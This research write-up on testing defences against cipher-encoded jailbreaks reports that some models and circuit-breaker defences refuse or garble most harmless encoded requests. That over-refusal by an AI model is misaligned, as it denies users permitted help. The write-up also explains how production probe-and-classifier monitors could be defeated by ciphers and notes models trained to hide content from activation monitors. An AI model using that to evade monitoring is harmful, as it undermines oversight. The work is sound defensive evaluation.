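How a model learned a cipher could affect its activations. A model fine-tuned on many examples may be able to decode the text within its layers. A model given only the rules in a prompt may have to write out the plain text first, in which case a probe limited to the input could score near chance. Neither study tested ciphers explained in a prompt.

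Common ciphers would allow a test without fine-tuning. In 2025, *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet decrypted easy ciphers fairly well, followed by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All three struggled with harder ciphers and with Bacon's cipher, which is simple but rare in pretraining text and increased the number of tokens almost eightfold. Newer models can probably decode more. A researcher would need an open model that reliably decodes a common cipher, because reading activations requires access to the model's internals.

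### Probes in production

Model developers can run probes on their own models, and by January 2026 both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had described probes built for production. A large part of the appeal is that probes add little computation, because the model already computes the activations they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter model.

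Their system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a linear probe on all layers, trained on scores averaged over 16 tokens. It monitors the request and then the answer as the model writes it. In tests on saved jailbreak attempts, probes on fewer layers did worse. That is encouraging for detecting harm in encoded text, since a developer who uses every layer doesn't have to guess which ones will contain the decoded meaning.

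If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The final score combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside real traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. The system marked 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or roughly 1 in 110 of the exchanges that reached the second stage. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system and found one serious vulnerability. No tester found a single method that got it to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

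The combined score could be a weakness if Sonnet can read a cipher that Haiku can't. With a probe score of 4 and a classifier score of −5, the final score would be about −0.05, so the second stage would cancel out the probe's high score. This may not happen in practice, because Cunningham and colleagues say Anthropic trains its input classifiers to block ciphers. But after that training, the system's success isn't evidence that it works on held-out encodings. The refusal rate of 0.05% is also weak evidence of how the system handles harmless ciphered text, which is probably a tiny share of ordinary traffic.

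Checking the answer together with the request seemed to help against disguised text. A classifier that did this had 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an earlier system that checked the two separately. The rate was less than half as high, although two vulnerabilities are too few for a precise comparison. Both systems used separate language models, not probes, as classifiers.

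The probes that Kramár and colleagues tested on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cover less of the exchange. They read activations from one middle layer, and only on the user's input, so they would miss harm that becomes readable only when the model writes out a decoded request. The findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues found that probes are fragile when the input differs from the training data. Without training on very long inputs, a standard attention-based probe missed 87.88% of the attacks placed in them, while the selected probe missed 3.03%. The selected probe still missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten to be harder to detect. The paper gives no separate results for encodings.

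Researchers have also trained models to hide content from activation monitors, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Neither cipher study tested an attacker who optimised against the probe.

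## Telling recognition of harm from refusal of anything encoded

Suppose a model refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests written in look-alike characters. It may have recognised the harm, or it may refuse anything written that way, including a request for a recipe. Both behaviours give the same refusal rate and the same low attack success rate, however many harmful prompts are tested. Testing harmless prompts in the same characters will tell them apart, because a model that recognises harm should answer most of them.

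Blanket refusal of encoded text is not evidence that a defence detects harm in that text. It isn't necessarily a fault, though, and an operator whose customers never use look-alike characters might prefer it.

The harm gap combines the two refusal rates:

$$\Delta=r_{\text{harmful}}-r_{\text{harmless}}.$$

With rates written as fractions, a model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one has a gap of 1. A model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything both have a gap of 0, so the gap is informative only alongside the two rates it is calculated from.

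### Four models and 200 matched prompts

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) measured the gap using JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same themes. The shared themes matter because a model that avoids sensitive topics altogether would show a large gap if the harmless requests were unrelated.

The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Tülu-3-8B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama. None had circuit breakers or LAT, so the results describe ordinary safety training. Each rate in the table comes from 100 prompts, and another language model judged which replies were refusals.

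| Model | Harmful: plain | Harmful: look-alike | Harmless: plain | Harmless: look-alike | Gap: plain | Gap: look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Llama and Qwen behave almost identically in plain text. In look-alike characters, Llama refuses slightly more harmful requests, so a test with only harmful prompts would rank it as the safer model. But Llama also refuses 99 of the 100 harmless requests, while Qwen refuses 30. Encoding the text raises Mistral's refusals of harmful requests from 38 to 91, which looks like a large safety gain, but it also raises refusals of harmless ones from 1 to 63.

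The four models' refusal rates on encoded harmful requests differ by up to 0.08. In a simulation, four identical models would typically differ by 0.04 by chance, so this measure barely distinguishes them. Their refusal rates on encoded harmless requests differ by up to 0.69.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues checked whether poorer decoding of harmless requests could make a model refuse them more often. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and encoding they tested, the decoding scores for harmful and harmless text differed by at most 0.02. The exception was Tülu on look-alike characters, which scored 0.88 for harmful requests and 0.78 for harmless ones. Differences in length don't explain the gaps either, since matching the prompts on length changed no gap by more than 0.024.

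However, the judge also counted replies as refusals when they copied the request or were irrelevant to it. Two other models checked a sample of 200 replies, and their labels implied that 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals were copied or irrelevant replies. Leaving out copied replies hardly changed the look-alike gaps, but some of what looks like blanket refusal may still be a failure to engage with the text.

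Look-alike characters are also a mild encoding. The study replaced 21 letters, counting capitals separately, and left the rest in the Latin alphabet, so many alarming words kept part of their usual spelling. Qwen's gap of 0.61 is therefore weaker evidence that it recognises decoded harm than the same gap would be with a letter cipher.

### The effect of the template

Tests of encoded prompts usually put the encoded text in a template that announces the encoding and asks the model to work with it. A model might be reacting to the announcement, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran a third condition that kept the template but left the request in plain text. The losses in the last two columns are falls in the harm gap. The numbers come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.

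| Model | Gap, plain | Gap, template only | Gap, encoded | Loss from template | Loss from characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

The template alone causes most of Llama's collapse. When the template surrounds readable text, Llama refuses 83 of the 100 harmless requests, compared with 10 without it. Qwen refuses 12 with the template and 11 without it, so its loss comes from the changed characters. Someone who tested only plain and encoded prompts would have blamed the encoding in both cases.

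The template-only condition labels readable text as encoded, so Llama may be reacting partly to that false statement. The study also never tests look-alike characters without the announcement, which is the input a model gets when a user pastes in such text. Without that test, nobody can tell whether the losses from the template and the characters would stay the same if each were introduced alone.

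### A second encoding with different results

Only two of the seven encodings tested passed the checks on more than one model. None of the four models could read Base64. With several other encodings, the models copied back so much text that the refusal rates were unreliable. The second usable encoding replaces ordinary letters with Unicode's bold mathematical letters. The table compares it with look-alike characters in the same run.

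| Model | Bold: harmful | Bold: harmless | Bold: gap | Look-alike: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Mistral is missing because it couldn't read the bold letters. It refused every prompt written in them, so a test without a decoding check would have scored it as perfectly safe.

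Llama loses the harm gap completely in look-alike characters but not in bold letters, so the total loss isn't a general effect of encoding. Tülu has nearly the same gap in both encodings but refuses 93% of harmful requests in look-alike characters and only 44% in bold. A developer who reported only the gap would miss this difference in refusal rates, which matters a great deal for safety.

### Safety training stage by stage

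Ordinary safety training might restore the gap without any special defence. Tülu is useful for testing this because its developers released a version after each of three training stages: imitation of example replies, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. All three versions started from the same base model.

| Measure | After imitation | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
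|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Plain: harmless refused | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Plain: gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Look-alike: harmful refused | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Look-alike: harmless refused | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Look-alike: gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Shortfall from plain text | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The encoded gap rose from 0.20 to 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.38 for the increase. The plain gap rose by almost the same amount, so the shortfall widened in the middle stage but then returned to its starting level. Refusals of encoded harmful requests fell slightly over the same training, from 0.99 to 0.94, a change of five prompts that could be due to chance. A benchmark without harmless prompts would not have shown the improvement.

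That improvement may have little to do with recognising encoded harm. Refusals of harmless requests fell by 0.29 in plain text and by 0.31 in look-alike characters, as expected if the later stages simply made the model less inclined to refuse. Zhang, Xu and colleagues first interpreted the encoded results as a recovery specific to the encoding, but withdrew that claim once they had the plain-text results.

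### Why the researchers withdrew their probe result

The harm gap describes a model's replies, so it can't show whether Llama, which refused harmful and harmless text alike, still represented the difference internally. It could have, because Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried to answer this with a harmfulness direction fitted on plain text, but they withdrew the result because they had fitted the direction on all 200 requests and then scored it on encoded copies of the same requests. Applied unchanged to look-alike text, the direction had separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on all four models. This had looked like strong evidence that the models' representation of harm survived the encoding, even in Llama.

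An activation contains thousands of numbers, so a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of 200 prompts, even a random one. If the encoded copy of a request has an activation close to that of the original, the probe will give it the same label, whether or not the probe has learned anything about harm. The same problem had inflated the look-alike result on Llama Guard 3. When the researchers kept the test requests out of the fitting data, the scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, below what each model's probe achieved on new requests in plain text. With training sets of equal size, including the test requests in the fitting data raised the scores by 0.19 to 0.38.

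Length was another problem. Sorting these prompts by length alone gives an AUROC of about 0.65, and the lowest of the new scores was no better. Look-alike characters roughly quadruple the number of tokens per character, but almost evenly across prompts, so the longer requests stay longer.

The researchers had also mistaken statistical significance for sufficient evidence. They shuffled the harmful and harmless labels many times, and the probe scored better with the real labels on 14 of 15 encodings. This rules out chance, but a probe that responds to length would also pass. They then compared the scores with those on encodings that the models couldn't decode, where any signal must come from something other than decoded meaning. They set the threshold at two standard deviations above the average of those scores, and only two encodings exceeded it. As an invented example, if unreadable encodings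 averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the threshold would be 0.68. A score of 0.65 could then be clearly above chance without being evidence that the probe detects decoded harm.

Neither check caught the shared requests. Text that a model can't decode probably has activations far from those of its plain version, so the probe can't recognise the request, and the bar is too low for encodings the model decodes well. A stricter version of the shuffling test would catch the problem. If a probe fitted to random labels on the plain text predicts the same labels on the encoded copies, it is recognising individual requests rather than harm.

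Other work on probes uses similar controls. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in training data, requires both a task with random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) keeps each group of similar phrasings together when splitting the data. It also reports a deliberately flawed comparison in which the wording gave away the answer, and the probe scored a perfect 1.00 at every layer tested. A perfect score in the early layers should therefore make a researcher suspicious.

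Even without encoding, a probe can learn to detect something other than harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that separated harmful requests from ordinary ones with accuracy above 98%. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of these probes detected only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, which was not in its training data. The researchers then had a model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about bread. The Llama probes still flagged 75% to 91% of the rewritten requests.

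Wang and colleagues conclude that probes trained to detect harm learn sentence patterns and alarming words instead. Their evidence supports this for probes trained on collections that differ in style, but it doesn't show that the models lack a representation of harm, since training favours whichever difference most easily separates the collections. They also report accuracy at a fixed threshold, so some of the failures on new data could come from a shift in scores. A letter cipher hides alarming words but leaves length and sentence structure intact, so a probe could still use either to classify encoded text.

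The remaining evidence from the withdrawn result weakly suggests that a harm signal was present but that the encoding had damaged it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues don't claim even that much from 100 requests of each kind. The segment-coherence study suggests that the signal can survive under better conditions, since its plain-text probe worked well on ciphers that the model had learned.

### When a defended model neither refuses nor answers

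When the harm gap is used to measure circuit breakers, it needs to count gibberish as well as refusals, because a model often writes gibberish when its circuit breaker is triggered. Xie and colleagues say circuit breakers seemed to cause fewer unwanted refusals than their own method because the model suppresses some answers without refusing. A judge that looks only for refusals would miss those failures on harmless prompts.

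The choice of harmless prompts can hide the problem too. Zou and colleagues included XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, in the data on which RR trains a model to preserve its original representations. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compared the released RR models with versions trained without XSTest. The Llama model trained without it answered slightly fewer XSTest requests, and the Mistral model answered far fewer because it had learned to produce gibberish. Testing the released models on XSTest therefore makes them look better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones than they are.

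On other harmless prompts, circuit breaking increased refusals substantially. *X-Boundary* tested it on Llama-3-8B with added multi-turn training data, and refusals rose from 8% to 36% on OR-Bench and from 13.7% to 52% on PHTest, a similar set. On Mistral-7B, OR-Bench refusals rose from 4.3% to 55%. These tests were all in plain English. A defence that blocks so many harmless requests in familiar text could easily block more in an unfamiliar encoding, which would make its attack success rate look excellent.

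A tester should therefore count every reply that gives no useful answer as blocked, and record separately how many of these replies are refusals, gibberish or copied text. The harm gap is then the share of harmful requests that are blocked minus the share of harmless requests that are blocked.

### A test procedure for representation-level defences

These results suggest the following procedure, which works for circuit breakers, LAT and similar methods.

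1. **Hold out whole encoding families.** Keep every letter-substitution cipher out of training, for example, and test on several of them. A new random alphabet isn't much of a test if the defence trained on other random alphabets. The tester should also choose thresholds and layers on different requests from those in the final test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they made all such choices on their 200 test prompts.
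2. **Confirm decoding.** Ask the model, with and without the defence, to recover encoded text, and include harmless text of similar length and vocabulary. A model may refuse to decode harmful text that it can read. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly recovered 99% of harmless texts from a Caesar cipher but only 64% of harmful requests. The two sets differed in style, so refusal may not explain the whole difference. The tester should accept near-perfect decodings, since scoring by exact match would count a single wrong word as failure.
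3. **Run matched harmful and harmless requests in each form.** The forms are plain text, the template around plain text, and the template around encoded text. If real users would send encoded text without an announcement, add that as a fourth.
4. **Run the same prompts on the undefended model.** Otherwise the defence may get credit for refusals that the model already gave.
5. **Attack the defence adaptively.** Let testers who know how it works try many encodings and many attempts per request, and state whether they had the model's weights or only text access.

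The tester should also fit any probe on one set of requests and test it on encoded versions of different requests, then compare the result with those from a probe fitted to random labels and a classifier that uses only length. The alarm threshold should stay at the value set using plain-text data.

### One worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests two defences on a held-out letter cipher, using 200 harmful requests and 200 matched harmless ones. The undefended model and both defended versions each correctly decode at least 93% of a separate set of harmless texts. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests blocked, the share of harmless requests blocked, and the difference between them.

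| Form | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90, 0.05, gap 0.85 | 0.98, 0.08, gap 0.90 | 0.97, 0.07, gap 0.90 |
| Template only | 0.90, 0.08, gap 0.82 | 0.98, 0.12, gap 0.86 | 0.97, 0.10, gap 0.87 |
| Encoded | 0.40, 0.10, gap 0.30 | 0.95, 0.60, gap 0.35 | 0.85, 0.15, gap 0.70 |

Defence A has mostly learned to block the cipher. It blocks 60% of encoded harmless requests, up from 10% without a defence. The template doesn't explain the increase, because A blocks only 12% of harmless requests when the text inside the template is plain. Testing only harmful prompts would hide this problem and make A look better than B, because A blocks 95% of encoded harmful requests and B blocks 85%.

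The standard error of a gap with $n$ prompts of each kind is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_{\text{harmful}}(1-r_{\text{harmful}})+r_{\text{harmless}}(1-r_{\text{harmless}})}{n}}.$$

The standard error for the encoded prompts is about 0.041 without a defence, 0.038 for A and 0.036 for B. If the measurements are independent, A improves the encoded gap by 0.05 ± 0.11 at 95% confidence, so it may not have improved it at all. B improves it by 0.40 ± 0.11. B still isn't invariant to encoding, because its gap falls from 0.90 in plain text to 0.70 in the cipher.

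Testers who know how B works then make 100 attempts at each harmful request, with text access only, using several ciphers from the held-out family. They get harmful answers to half of the requests. B's blocked share of 0.85 therefore applies to a single attempt by someone who isn't trying to get round B. If the developer retrains B on the successful attempts, that cipher family is no longer held out, and the next test needs a different one.
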